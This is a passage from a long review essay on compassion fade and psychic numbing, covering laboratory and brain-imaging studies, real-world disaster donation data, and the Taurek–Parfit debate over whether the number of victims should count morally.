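A global catastrophe is a harder case, because an individual usually can't save anyone for certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive, and some action lowers that chance by one in a billion, to 9.9999999%. The *expected* number of lives saved is eight billion multiplied by one in a billion, or eight. This is the average over many repetitions of the same gamble.

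By that measure, the action is worth slightly less than the medicine. But the medicine saves ten people the donor could meet, while the action has a minute chance of saving everyone and will almost certainly change nothing. The action also removes only a hundred-millionth of the risk. If the chance of disaster had been two in a billion, the same action would have halved it and still saved eight expected lives. Anyone who confuses relative with absolute risk, a mistake Baron describes, would find the action far more worthwhile in the second case.

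Some evidence suggests that people respond weakly to probabilities as well as to numbers. Baron (1997), in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions*, cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay only 20% more to cut a risk by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. The devices protected the buyer, so the warm glow of charity is unlikely to explain this. In the water-plane experiment, some purifiers had only a 60% chance of working, which reduces the expected number of people kept alive from 1,500 to 900. Students rated planes with these purifiers 5.33, compared with 5.67 for planes with reliable ones, and would send them almost as often.

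A person who ignores a one-in-a-billion chance is not necessarily making an error. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the action might do harm. If there is a 55% chance that it lowers the risk by one in a billion and a 45% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from eight to 0.8. Philosophers also disagree about whether such tiny probabilities should count in full. A person who refuses on these grounds is not showing pseudo-inefficacy. If the action does prevent the catastrophe, everyone survives, so there is nobody left unhelped whose fate could discourage them.

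### Votes, protests, gifts and careers

The experiments on pseudo-inefficacy therefore provide little evidence about how people respond to a threat to everyone. They involved small or imaginary gifts to strangers, where the gift would work and the donor was safe. None tested protest, career choice, or any action whose effect depends on what thousands of other people do.

The closest evidence on voting is an online experiment by Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky (2021), in *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution*. People were less willing to give voluntarily in a group of 200 than in a group of four, but group size did not affect their votes for redistribution across the whole group. This may be because a gift leaves most of a large group without help, while a policy covers everyone. If so, people who see no point in donating to help with a huge problem might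 still vote for a government to tackle it. But this experiment was about sharing money, and a group of 200 is tiny compared with an electorate.

Whether a vote is futile depends on the election. Suppose, using invented figures, that one vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, and that the better result would lower the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would save eight million lives in expectation, so the vote would save 0.8 lives in expectation and be worth casting, even though it would almost certainly change nothing. In a district where one party always wins easily, the chance of deciding the result might be a thousand times smaller, and the vote would be nearly futile.

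A protester deciding whether to turn up needs to know the effect of one extra person, which is much harder to estimate than the average effect per protester. If a million protesters bring about the same reduction in risk, the average is eight expected lives each. One extra person's effect could be smaller or larger than that, because the protest might have succeeded with half the crowd, or a slightly larger crowd might have made the difference.

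Donations are closest to what the experiments tested, since small amounts of money add up. A gift to a research group can pay for a few hours of work even if the whole problem needs decades of it. But the gift adds nothing if the group already has more money than it can spend.

How much good someone does by taking a job depends on who would otherwise take it. If a researcher's work would lower the risk by one in a million, and the next candidate would do 90% as well, taking the job lowers it by only one in ten million, which is still 800 expected lives. Lim and DeSteno used a fake test score to strengthen people's belief in their own efficacy. That belief might make someone care more about the problem, but it would not help them work out whether the next candidate is nearly as good.

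## Bodily and brain measures, and tests of why feeling fades

Almost all the evidence so far consists of what people gave, said they would give, or said they felt. Someone reading about eight starving children may say she feels more than she would for one because she thinks she should, whether or not she does. Bodily measures are harder to fake, and they record a response as it happens. Researchers have used electrodes to detect tiny movements of the facial muscles, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow to show which parts of the brain are more active.

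Neither method measures compassion itself. Researchers usually put people into a known mental state and record their brain activity. Inferring the state from the activity is called reverse inference, and *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* explains that it is risky when several states could produce the same activity. For example, many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, although effort without conflict also produces it. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes this mistake but rejects the view that all such inferences are invalid. A scan is stronger evidence of a particular mental state when the brain region has fewer other functions. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, brain areas that contribute to moral judgment generally have other functions too.

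### Smiling at one child

*Compassion Fade* includes a study of the muscle that draws back the cheek in a smile. Västfjäll and colleagues showed each of 107 Swedish students a series of appeals for one, two and eight named children. For each group size, students received 70 kronor and decided how much to give in response to each appeal, knowing that one of their decisions, picked at random, would count.

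On a standardised scale, activity in the smiling muscle averaged 0.41 for one child, 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight. Nearly all of the drop was between one child and two. Donations fell more evenly, from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. The frowning muscle, which researchers use as a sign of unpleasant feeling, was most active for eight children, but the trend was not significant.

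Smiling is an ambiguous measure of compassion for a starving child. Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that it reflects either compassion or the warm glow of expecting to help, and some students may have just smiled at an appealing face. Warm glow would fit the earlier meta-analysis, in which people expected to feel less good about helping larger groups but felt no less concern for the victims. Students who smiled more at a single child also tended to give more, but this doesn't show that the feeling caused them to give, since people who have already decided to give may smile about it.

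### News about one person and about many

In *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of 21 German speakers while an actor read them 20 stories in the style of radio news. Some stories were upsetting, such as one about a rape, and others were neutral, such as one about a museum guide copying artwork. The events happened to one person or to many. Half of the stories about many people gave a number, between 24 and 50,000, and the rest used phrases such as "thousands of".

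A set of brain regions linked to empathy in earlier studies was more active during stories about one person. The clearest difference was in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is often active when people consider someone else's point of view. Ye and colleagues concluded that the brain has a limited capacity to take other people's perspectives, and that this may explain indifference to mass suffering.

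The medial prefrontal cortex responded more to stories about one person than to stories about thousands, even when the story was neutral and nobody in it needed compassion. A simpler explanation is that only a story about one person has a main character whose thoughts a listener can follow. The right anterior insula, which researchers associate with sharing other people's feelings, responded to how upsetting the story was and not to the number of people. A few other regions, including the middle cingulate cortex, responded more to one person only when the story was upsetting, which is closer to what compassion fade predicts.

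The experiment can't show how the response changes between 24 people and 50,000, because it treated all numbers in that range as "many". It also had only about five stories of each kind, so peculiarities of a few stories could have affected the result.

### Two hundred headlines

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler used many more stories and a wider range of numbers. In 2019 they scanned 25 people living in the UK while each read 200 headlines based on real events. Each headline gave the number of people in danger, the country and the cause, and two seconds later the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared beneath it. The numbers ran from one to tens of thousands, in five ranges: one, 2–10, 11–50, 51–500 and more than 500. Half the headlines were about the UK, and the rest were about 56 other countries.

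The headlines were mixed with 100 similar messages about money. Participants started with a million credits, and each credit was an entry in a draw for one of two £50 prizes. Each message put some of the credits at risk. These messages were a check on whether people can take in a number on a screen in two seconds. If brain activity changed with the number of credits but not with the number of lives, the short reading time could not explain the lack of response to lives.

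Activity in visual areas and part of the prefrontal cortex rose with the number of credits at risk. For lives at home, no region became more active as the number grew, and many became less active, including the medial prefrontal cortex and an area where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Eleven regions responded significantly differently to the number of lives at home than to the number of credits. On average, activity in these regions fell as the number of lives grew and rose as the number of credits grew.

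For lives abroad, activity in most of the responsive regions followed an inverted U. It was low for a single person, higher for intermediate numbers and lower again for the largest. However, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler chose to test for this shape partly because they had seen it in their plots. Their test compared the average response to the three middle ranges with the average for the smallest and largest, so a response that rose once and then stayed level would also pass. For example, if the responses were 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the middle three would average 1 and the two ends 0.5. The plots show a decline for the largest groups, but the test alone doesn't establish one.

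Other results from the same people make it hard to interpret the falling activity as falling compassion. In three brain regions that earlier research had linked to feeling for others in pain, the difference between the responses to "DEAD" and "ALIVE" grew with the number of victims, both at home and abroad. After the scan, participants also said they felt worse about headlines with more victims. The falling activity came in the two seconds before they knew whether anyone had died, when a single person in danger may have been easier to imagine.

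Where the victims lived also mattered. In the same three brain regions, only deaths in the UK produced a stronger response than survival. Participants attributed any bias towards their own country more to the chance that events there would affect them or someone they knew than to identifying with the victims. If so, part of the response to UK deaths may have been worry about themselves. Harris (2026), in *University of Sussex neuroscientists reveal limits of human compassion for global crises*, reports the researchers' caution that scans show patterns of activity and not a single explanation of behaviour.

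### From £13,175 a life to £7

The participants also did a payment task outside the scanner. They imagined being a government minister with up to £100,000 to spend on each of 12 flood projects, six in the UK and six abroad. They were told not to spend money unnecessarily. They allocated an average of £13,175 for one life in the UK, £7.04 per life for 10,812 lives in the UK, and £6.33 per life for 10,903 lives in the Philippines.

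The £100,000 spending limit made most of this fall in the amount per life unavoidable, though it looks like an almost total loss of concern. Paying £13,175 for each of 10,812 people would cost about £142 million, but the limit meant nobody could spend more than £9.25 per life on that project. The amount per life fell by a factor of about 1,870, and the limit alone would have forced a fall by a factor of about 1,420. The table shows the limit's effect on four of the UK projects.

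| Lives saved | Average per life | Average total | Most the limit allowed per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 | £100,000 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 | £20,000 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 | £3,125 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 | £9.25 |

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that the amount offered per life was already falling steeply at small numbers of lives, where few people reached the £100,000 limit. Only two or three of the 25 participants chose the limit for one, five and 32 lives. Participants could have offered an average of £13,175 per life for five people under the limit, but they offered less than a quarter of that.

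This is a good reply, but those two or three people have a large influence on the averages. Two people spending £100,000 on one life account for £8,000 of the £13,175 average, and three account for £12,000. Because £100,000 was the limit, they could not spend more on a larger group. If the same three people chose the limit each time, the other 22 spent an average of about £1,300 on one life and £12,600 on 32, more than nine times as much. If only two did, the others spent about three times as much on the 32. Both increases are well short of 32 times, so spending per life still fell among people who were free to spend more, but by less than the overall averages suggest.

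Total spending rose with the number of lives throughout the table, while activity in many brain regions fell. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler suggest that the falling activity may reduce what people spend per life, while other mental processes partly offset this when people set a budget. The study had too few participants to test whether those whose activity fell most also spent the least on large groups.

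### Holding feeling down

If feeling does fall as numbers grow, it may be because a crowd fails to arouse it or because people stop themselves from feeling it. Cameron and Payne (2011), in *Escaping Affect*, argued for the second explanation: people hold their feelings down because they expect mass suffering to overwhelm them, or expect to have to pay to help. In a preliminary study, 61 students thought that helping eight children from Darfur would cost more than helping one. Cameron and Payne also noted that 15 of 22 studies showing a collapse of compassion had asked for a donation.

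In their first experiment, they showed 120 students pictures of one or eight named children from Darfur. Half the students expected only to rate their feelings, while the other half also expected to be asked how much they would donate. Students who didn't expect the donation question reported more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it reported slightly less for eight, but chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time. The stronger evidence was that expecting the question lowered compassion for eight children but hardly changed it for one.

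The students' beliefs about whether their help would make a difference did not vary significantly with the number of children or the request. This gives some reason to doubt that the drop-in-the-bucket feeling explains the result, although the experiment was small.

In the second experiment, 60 students saw one, four or eight children and expected to be asked for a donation. For a minute they moved a slider to show how upset they felt, then answered questions about how skilled they were at managing their emotions. Skilled students were less upset when there were more children, while unskilled students showed no significant difference. The gap between skilled and unskilled students became significant only after 30 seconds. The skilled students' feeling for the larger groups never rose sharply and then fell, so Cameron and Payne concluded that these students had prevented the feeling from developing.

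In the third experiment, 112 students looked at one or eight children. Half were told to stay detached, and the other half to let themselves feel whatever came. Distress grew during the minute in both groups for one child, but for eight it grew only among the students told to feel freely. Cameron and Payne took this as evidence that suppression can cause the collapse. But distress about the eight children was not significantly lower among the students told to stay detached than among the others. Even a clear reduction would have shown only that people can suppress feeling when asked, not that they do so unprompted.

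The Swedish smiling study seems to count against suppression as an explanation. People who want to avoid distress should suppress unpleasant feelings, but the students lost pleasant ones, and the frowning muscle showed no significant change. Cameron and Payne's third experiment suggests that suppressing distress may dull other feelings too. Among students who saw eight children, those trying to stay detached reported weaker feelings overall, with pleasant and unpleasant ones added together. The evidence is thin, because this effect of detachment was not clearly larger for eight children than for one.

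### A rerun with 1,177 people

In *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022) repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 Americans. The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, who had developed the rival explanation. They used the original pictures and instructions but got a different result. People reported *more* compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a donation request, and expecting one did not detectably change the gap. They also felt worse after seeing eight children. Their hypothetical donations did not differ significantly.

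Hagman and colleagues also identified two problems with the original design. One of the nine questions that measured compassion asked whether it was appropriate to give money, which could have made everyone think about donating. To test this, they put the question either first or last, but its position did not change the effect of the number of children.

The other, more serious problem was that pictures of needy children look like a charity appeal, so people may expect a request even if nobody mentions one. About 59% of the group without a request said they had expected to be asked for money, compared with 67% of the other group, so the instructions had changed the expectations of only about one person in 12.

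This weakens the original experiment and also the rerun as a test of suppression, because an experiment that barely changes people's expectations can't show much about their effect. Hagman and colleagues therefore compared people who said they had expected a request with those who said they hadn't. Both groups felt more for eight children, and those who expected a request felt more compassion overall. But people who are moved by a picture may be more likely to think about donating, so this comparison doesn't show that expecting a request has no effect.

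They did not repeat the other two experiments. They asked at least some participants how well they managed their emotions, and found no sign that this changed the effect of number. But they measured compassion with a single set of ratings, which could miss a difference that develops over a minute. The suppression account therefore now rests mainly on two experiments with 172 students in total.

The rerun also does not support Slovic and Västfjäll's favoured explanation, that people have a limited capacity to feel for many victims. It would have done so if feeling had collapsed in both groups, but feeling rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, which neither explanation predicts.

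### Divided attention

The best direct evidence for a limit on attention comes from *Attentional mechanisms in the generation of sympathy* (Dickert and Slovic, 2009). The researchers showed 58 students in Oregon pictures of sick children for three seconds at a time and asked how much sympathy they felt for one particular child, who appeared either alone or beside seven others. On a scale from 0 to 300, sympathy averaged 183.4 for a child shown alone and 169.5 for the same child shown with others. The drop was larger when students learned which child to rate only after the pictures had disappeared. A second experiment, with 48 people in Bonn and only three other children, also found a small drop.

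Suppression doesn't explain this easily. The researchers had promised to make the donation themselves, so sympathy wouldn't cost the students any money, and three seconds is much less than the half-minute it took for skill at managing emotions to make a significant difference in Cameron and Payne's experiment. But Dickert and Slovic asked about one child in the group, not the whole group. If sympathy for each of eight children falls by 8%, sympathy for all eight together could still be more than seven times as great as for one child alone. Divided attention could therefore make total sympathy grow more slowly without making it fall.

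If the suppression account is right, people should also avoid empathising with groups. In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) put forward a later version of the account, in which people also avoid empathy because it takes mental effort. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, 296 Americans chose before each picture whether to share the feelings of the people in it or describe their appearance. Contrary to the prediction, they chose feelings more often for groups (53% of trials) than for one person (34%), even though they rated sharing feelings as harder work than describing. But nobody in the pictures was in need, and describing a group in three words is harder than describing one face, so some participants may have chosen feelings to avoid the description.

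### An experiment that could decide

A better test would vary cost and attention separately. Researchers could tell half the participants that a sponsor had already paid for the children's treatment and that nobody would ask them for money, then check that they believed it. In each half, some participants would see eight children together and others would see them one at a time, for several seconds each. If people suppress feeling because of the expense, removing the expense should restore it even when the children appear together. If divided attention is the cause, showing the children one at a time should restore feeling even in people who expect to pay. If removing the expense did not restore feeling, that would count only against the idea that people suppress feeling to avoid paying, because they might also suppress it for fear of being overwhelmed.

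The two explanations predict opposite effects from a distracting task. Suppressing feelings takes mental effort, so people who have to remember a long number while looking at eight children should suppress less and feel more. If feeling fades because attention is limited, the same task should make them feel less. Cameron and Payne mention a similar experiment on moral hypocrisy, in which a distracting task made people less likely to excuse in themselves what they condemned in others.

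Any such experiment first needs a reliable drop in feeling, but Hagman and colleagues found a rise, and the replication of Kogut and Ritov's study with 1,835 people found no significant difference in distress or sympathy. Researchers might do best to start by repeating the smiling study with a larger sample, because it found a clear drop without relying on what people said they felt.

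## Real donations, news coverage and disasters

In most of the experiments so far, people gave small or imaginary sums in response to an appeal that a researcher had written. After a real disaster, people give their own money, sometimes a lot of it, but researchers don't control what they see before giving.

### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

In September 2015, a photograph showed a drowned Syrian refugee, three-year-old Alan Kurdi, lying face down on a Turkish beach. More than 20 million people saw it on social media, and the next day it was on front pages around the world. By then, the war in Syria had killed at least 250,000 people. In 2017, Slovic and three colleagues published a study of how the public had responded to the picture.

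Google searches for "Syria", "refugees" and "Aylan", the name most news reports used, jumped within days. They fell over the following weeks but stayed above their August level. The researchers also obtained records from a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees, which had opened a month before the photograph appeared. The table leaves out single gifts of more than a million kronor.

| Period | Average given per day (kronor) | Multiple of the week before |
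|---|---|---|
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 56 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 12 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

The number of donations rose even more, over a hundredfold, so the average gift shrank. The fund also gained 1,061 new monthly donors in September, compared with 106 in August. Slovic and his colleagues report that only 0.02% of them had cancelled by January, but that is less than one person, so they probably meant 2%.

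The comparison has no control group, and in that same week thousands of refugees were stranded in Budapest and Germany agreed to let them in. Still, the photograph probably contributed to such a sudden rise.

Slovic and his colleagues also conclude from the searches that the world was "basically asleep" while the Syrian death toll climbed, but their search data begin in August 2015, more than four years into the war. Some people had responded earlier. *The donation response to natural disasters*, by Smith, Ottoni-Wilhelm and Scharf, lists the appeals of the Disasters Emergency Committee (DEC), which raises money for thirteen British aid charities. Its March 2013 appeal for Syria raised £27 million.

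Nobody could help Kurdi any more, and the Swedish donors' money went to a large group of refugees, so they weren't choosing one victim over many. The study shows that one identified victim can draw attention to a group, but it can't show whether a photograph of five drowned children would have raised more or less money.

Donations also fall quickly after appeals for disasters with many victims, so the rapid fading does not show that feeling for a single victim is unusually short-lived. Smith and colleagues followed more than 100,000 British donors through six DEC appeals. Giving to the DEC and its member charities rose to about eight times its normal level in the first week and was back to normal after two or three months.

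### Crowds on GoFundMe

Campaigns on the crowdfunding website GoFundMe picture different numbers of people, which allows a closer look at group size. For *Compassion for all* (2023), a working paper, Dominik Meier of the University of Basel downloaded more than 60,000 campaigns from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. A neural network counted the people in each campaign's main photograph.

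A campaign for a football team involves more people than one for a sick child, but the two also attract different sums for other reasons. Meier therefore compared campaigns that were in the same category and had similar written descriptions. The analysis also controlled for factors such as the target amount, the campaign's age and its position on the page, and some versions controlled for facial expressions.

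The published version, *Compassion for All* (2024), found that each extra person pictured added less to the money raised than the one before. In *The Compassion Fade Effect* (2025), a summary of that version, Vuk Vuković of KU Leuven reports a sample of nearly 30,000 campaigns, which raised an average of about $3,500. Each extra person was associated with about 1% more donations and $25 more in total. Giving peaked at six people and then declined.

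If each extra person pictured adds $25, a campaign picturing six people would raise about 4% more than one picturing a single person. That corresponds to a power curve with an exponent of 0.02, as flat as the answers shoppers in Atlanta malls gave about birds. The rise before the peak is probably steeper, because the $25 average includes the later decline.

The decline itself is less certain. In the working paper, Meier added a squared term to allow for a bend, which turns the line into a parabola. A parabola that bends downward must eventually fall, even if real donations only level off. None of the 256 main models without that term showed a significant fall as the number of people grew. Those models reused the same campaigns, so they are far from 256 independent tests.

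Meier attributes the rise to GoFundMe displaying campaigns side by side in a grid. Someone who sees a single appeal for four people can't easily tell whether four is a lot. It clearly is when they also see an appeal for one person, and most people agree that helping more people is better. Meier cites an experiment in which people offered twice as much for 200 polar bears as for 100 when they compared the two, but the same amount when they saw only one.

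However, Meier had no comparison group of donors who saw only one campaign, so the study can't show that the grid made the difference. Many people give because a friend sends them a link, and they never look at the grid. The result could also arise because five people in a photograph have more friends and relatives who might give than one person does. Meier tried to adjust for this using the number of times people had shared each campaign, and the effect of group size was stronger without that adjustment.

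The number of people in the picture also isn't the same as the number who need help. A picture may show a family gathered around one sick child, and Meier advises fundraisers to show the whole family in such a case. The study is therefore a more direct test of how a campaign should look than of whether donors place more value on saving more lives.

### Giving to the dead

Evangelidis and van den Bergh (2013), in *The Number of Fatalities Drives Disaster Aid*, found that donations after natural disasters depended on how many people had died but not on how many survivors were affected, even though only survivors can use the aid. The Association for Psychological Science's *Disaster Relief Donations Track Number of People Killed, Not Survivors* gives an estimate of about $9,300 in donations for each death.

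That figure depends heavily on a few events. Smith and colleagues reanalysed the same data, which cover 381 disasters, including 124 that attracted private aid. They got $9,254 per death with every disaster included, $3,864 without the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and $1,109 without the tsunami or the 2010 Haiti earthquake.

Analyzing the data with logarithms, which compares percentage changes, gave steadier results. Among disasters that received aid, a 10% increase in deaths was associated with 4.7% more money. A 10% increase in people affected was associated with 1.2% more, but this result was not statistically significant. Whether a disaster received any aid depended about equally on the number of deaths and the number of people affected.

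The exponent of 0.47 is close to the square-root curve's 0.5. It drops to 0.34 without the four disasters that received the most aid, and it was 0.30 in a separate set of 33 DEC appeals. All three exponents imply that total giving rises with the death toll while the amount per death falls.

The response may be steeper for the largest disasters. When Smith and colleagues fitted separate lines above and below about 5,800 deaths, the exponent was 0.26 for the smaller disasters and 1.5 for the larger ones. Above that level, aid grew faster than the number of deaths, which is the opposite of numbing. But only eight disasters were that deadly, and individual DEC appeals show how much can depend on things other than the toll:

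| Appeal | Deaths | People affected | Raised by the DEC | Raised per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | 250,000 | 5.0 million | £392 million | £1,570 |
| Myanmar cyclone, 2008 | 138,366 | 2.4 million | £19.5 million | £140 |
| Haiti earthquake, 2010 | 222,570 | 3.7 million | £107 million | £480 |
| Pakistan floods, 2010 | 2,113 | 20.4 million | £71 million | £33,600 |
| Philippines typhoon, 2013 | 7,354 | 16.1 million | £97 million | £13,200 |
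| Nepal earthquake, 2015 | 8,969 | 5.6 million | £87 million | £9,700 |

The cyclone in Myanmar killed nearly 19 times as many people as the typhoon in the Philippines, but its appeal raised a fifth as much. Myanmar's military government was obstructing foreign aid, so donors had reason to doubt that their money would reach anyone. The Pakistan floods killed far fewer people than the Myanmar cyclone, but their appeal raised more than three times as much, perhaps because the floods affected so many people.

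Evangelidis and van den Bergh see donors' weak response to survivors as a mistake that sends money to the wrong places. Deaths are a poor guide to need. Across 12,470 natural disasters between 1968 and 2015, Smith and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.04) between the number of people killed and the number affected. The database lists a 2002 drought in India that affected 300 million people and killed none.

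But "affected" is vague, and agencies count affected people in very different ways. Random errors in a count make its link with donations look weaker than it is, so donors may respond to survivors more than the analysis suggests. Donors may also sensibly trust the death toll more.

Evangelidis and van den Bergh's own experiments support the idea that vagueness matters. According to the Association for Psychological Science, people gave more weight to survivors described as "homeless" than to survivors described as "affected". Comparing two earthquakes had a similar effect. People who compared one that killed 4,500 and affected 7,500 with another that killed 7,500 and affected 4,500 favoured the one with more survivors in need. They kept to this approach when they then allocated money for a third disaster.

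### Donations in a war

Klymak, Kosenko and colleagues (2025), in *Charitable Giving in Wartime*, avoided comparing very different disasters by following one Ukrainian charity from day to day. They analysed almost 2.9 million donations to Come Back Alive, which buys equipment for the Ukrainian military. They argue that the number of civilians killed on a given day is partly random, because missiles miss and air defences sometimes knock them off course. If so, differences in giving between more and less deadly days are probably due to the deaths or to the news about them.

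A 1% rise in civilian casualties increased same-day donations by 0.25% to 0.36%, or by 0.11% to 0.14% with many more controls. Donations peaked within three days, and the effect had disappeared by the tenth day. Including the later days, the total increase was about 0.8%, which is fairly close to proportional. That figure may partly reflect further attacks, because one day's casualties can predict the next day's in the model.

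In the same model, a 1% increase in mentions of military events in the Ukrainian media raised total donations by about 1.4% after allowing for casualties.

Most of these donors lived in Ukraine, were in danger themselves, and were paying for weapons and other equipment to defend the country rather than helping distant strangers. Anger, fear and the wish to win could all make giving rise with the death toll, even if donors felt no more compassion for larger numbers of victims. The study is good evidence that large numbers of deaths can move people, but it provides little evidence of how Ukrainians would respond to a famine abroad.

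### The tone of the news

The strongest claim that concern falls as deaths rise outside the laboratory comes from a study of language. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues collected about 118,000 texts that mentioned a number of deaths, taken from the *New York Times*, online news sites and Reddit discussions. A program scored each text by averaging people's ratings of its words, from 1 (most negative) to 9 (most positive).

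In both sets of news articles, the language was most negative when 10 to 99 people had died and least negative when 1,000 or more had died. On Reddit, the number of deaths had no systematic effect on how negative the language was. In all three sources, though, writers used calmer words for the largest death tolls.

In the news articles, the differences are statistically significant but tiny. For the same kind of event, a thousandfold increase in deaths made the language more positive by about 0.02 points in the *New York Times* and 0.03 on the news sites. Articles containing the word "terrorism" were more negative by about 0.08 points in both.

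Articles that mention large death tolls may also use calmer language because of their subject. An article that mentions thirty deaths is often about a recent bombing, while one that mentions fifty thousand may be about health statistics or a past war. Bhatia and colleagues allowed for sixteen contexts, such as war and disease, but these categories are too broad to separate news of a battle from coverage of its anniversary. They also acknowledge that editorial rules shape the language and that word scores don't directly measure what a writer feels.

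Even if the writers did feel less, the scores are averages for each text, so they don't reflect how many texts were written. If a newspaper printed one angry article about a murder and a hundred sober ones about an earthquake, it would be unreasonable to conclude that its editors cared less about the earthquake.

### Reach and generosity

News coverage complicates all these records because it depends partly on the death toll. Coverage abroad also depends on social ties between the countries and on the kind of disaster, with earthquakes getting more attention than floods or droughts. The economist David Strömberg tried to isolate the effect of coverage on whether the US government sent aid. He used events such as the Olympics, which push disasters out of the news but don't change how many people die. In his results, which Smith and colleagues reproduce, a tenfold rise in deaths increased the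 chance of aid by ten percentage points in an ordinary analysis. When he used the competing news to correct for coverage, the increase was two points and no longer statistically significant.

People also give because someone asks them to. Among the British donors, Smith and colleagues found no significant rise in giving in the three to six days between a disaster and the DEC's appeal, although the disaster was already in the news. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a doubling, but the appeal raised giving to eight times its normal level.

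In laboratory studies, everyone reads the appeal and researchers measure how much each person gives. Disaster records measure total donations, which also depend on how many people hear about the disaster. Suppose one disaster kills 100 times as many people as another and reaches four times as many potential donors. If people who hear about either one are equally likely to give and give the same amount, the deadlier disaster raises four times as much. Donations then rise with deaths to the power of 0.30, the same exponent as in the DEC appeals, even though the number of deaths doesn't affect any donor's decision in this example.

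The records are therefore compatible with a donor response that stays flat or rises slowly as deaths increase. They are harder to reconcile with a steep fall. On the collapse curve with an exponent of −0.5, people who heard about the deadlier disaster would give a tenth as much on average, so its appeal would have to reach forty times as many people to raise four times the money. That is unlikely for DEC appeals, since national broadcasters carry all of them. The records are more consistent with the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's study, which found no significant fall, than with the original.

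## Whether concern ought to grow with the number of victims

People who respond no more strongly as a death toll rises are making a mistake only if their response ought to grow, and no experiment can show that it should. The answer may also differ for judgments, payments and feelings. Someone who judges eight deaths to be no worse than one is wrong if eight deaths are worse. Someone who pays the same amount to prevent either may have no more money to give. Someone who feels no sadder about eight deaths than about one may not be making a mistake, unless a feeling can be too weak for what it is about.

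### Whether eight deaths are worse than one

The argument that concern should grow in proportion to the number of victims starts from what each victim loses. A girl with a fatal illness loses as much by dying whether she is the only sick child in her village or one of eight. If her death matters because of what she loses, it matters equally in both cases, and the same is true of the other seven children's deaths. Eight equal losses then add up to eight times the loss of one.

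In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek denied that the losses of different people add up. He imagined owning a drug that six dying people need. One of them needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people think the five should get it. Taurek said he would flip a coin, to give each of the six an even chance of living, and that he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

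Suppose the drug belonged to David, and someone urged him to give it up because five deaths would be worse than one. Taurek thought David could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for David if he died, and worse for each of the five if they died, but none of the five would lose more than David. Nobody suffers all five losses, just as nobody suffers a migraine because many people each have a minor headache. Taurek thought David would do nothing wrong by keeping his drug, and concluded that anyone else who owned it would do nothing wrong by giving it to David.

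Derek Parfit (1978) rejected both the conclusion about David and the claim about adding in *Innumerate Ethics*. He argued that David may save himself because his own life is at stake, but that a bystander who would lose nothing either way has no such excuse. On adding, he pointed out that fifty headaches in one person's life can involve more suffering than a single migraine, even though the person never feels them all at once. He saw no reason why the sum should stop making sense when the headaches belong to fifty people. He also thought that equal concern for each person favours the larger group, because each additional person counts as much as the others.

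Parfit's argument about David is stronger than Taurek's. Taurek's principle implies that if a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, a bystander may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepted this, but few people would.

The dispute about adding is harder to settle, since repeating that the sum is larger doesn't refute Taurek. But his view has a problem when the groups overlap. In a footnote he mentions a choice between saving A, saving A and B, and saving C. His reasoning seems to require a coin toss between C and A, and another between C and the pair. But if C ties with both of those options, saving A alone should tie with saving A and B, and saving A and B is plainly better. Taurek could reply that having no reason to prefer either of two options is not the same as a tie. Cohen (2014) also argues, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, that the view leads to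 inconsistent choices.

Taurek did allow one way for numbers to matter. In his example, a coast guard captain can reach only one end of an erupting island. Suppose 90 people are in the north and 10 are in the south. If the islanders had agreed on a policy before knowing where they would be, saving the larger group would have given each of them a 90% chance of rescue, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They could all accept that policy without believing that 90 deaths are worse than 10. This gives a government some reason to count lives even if Taurek is right, although people who know they will always live at the less populated end have no reason to agree.

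Taurek's argument offers a limited defence of caring equally about one child and eight, but no support for caring more about the one. He thought that a person deciding whether to make a sacrifice should compare it with what any single beneficiary stands to lose. A donor who reasons this way could give the same amount towards a $300,000 drug whether it saves one child or eight. But if each child needs a separate dose, each has a separate claim, and the donor's reason for buying the first dose applies equally to the second.

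### What a limited budget can explain

Even a donor who agrees with Parfit can't always give in proportion to the number of victims. Someone with $1,000 to give who offers $50 to save one child would reach their limit at twenty children, and would need $5,000 to save a hundred at the same rate.

Giving to a cause levels off sooner as its victims increase if the donor also supports other causes. Suppose a donor divides $1,000 among causes in proportion to the number of people each one helps. A famine with 1% of those people gets $10. If the number of famine victims grows a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the famine gets $503, about fifty times as much. But if it started with 20% of the people, its share rises only from $200 to $962, less than five times as much. A power curve with an exponent of 0.34 would give the same increase, even though the donor counts every person equally.

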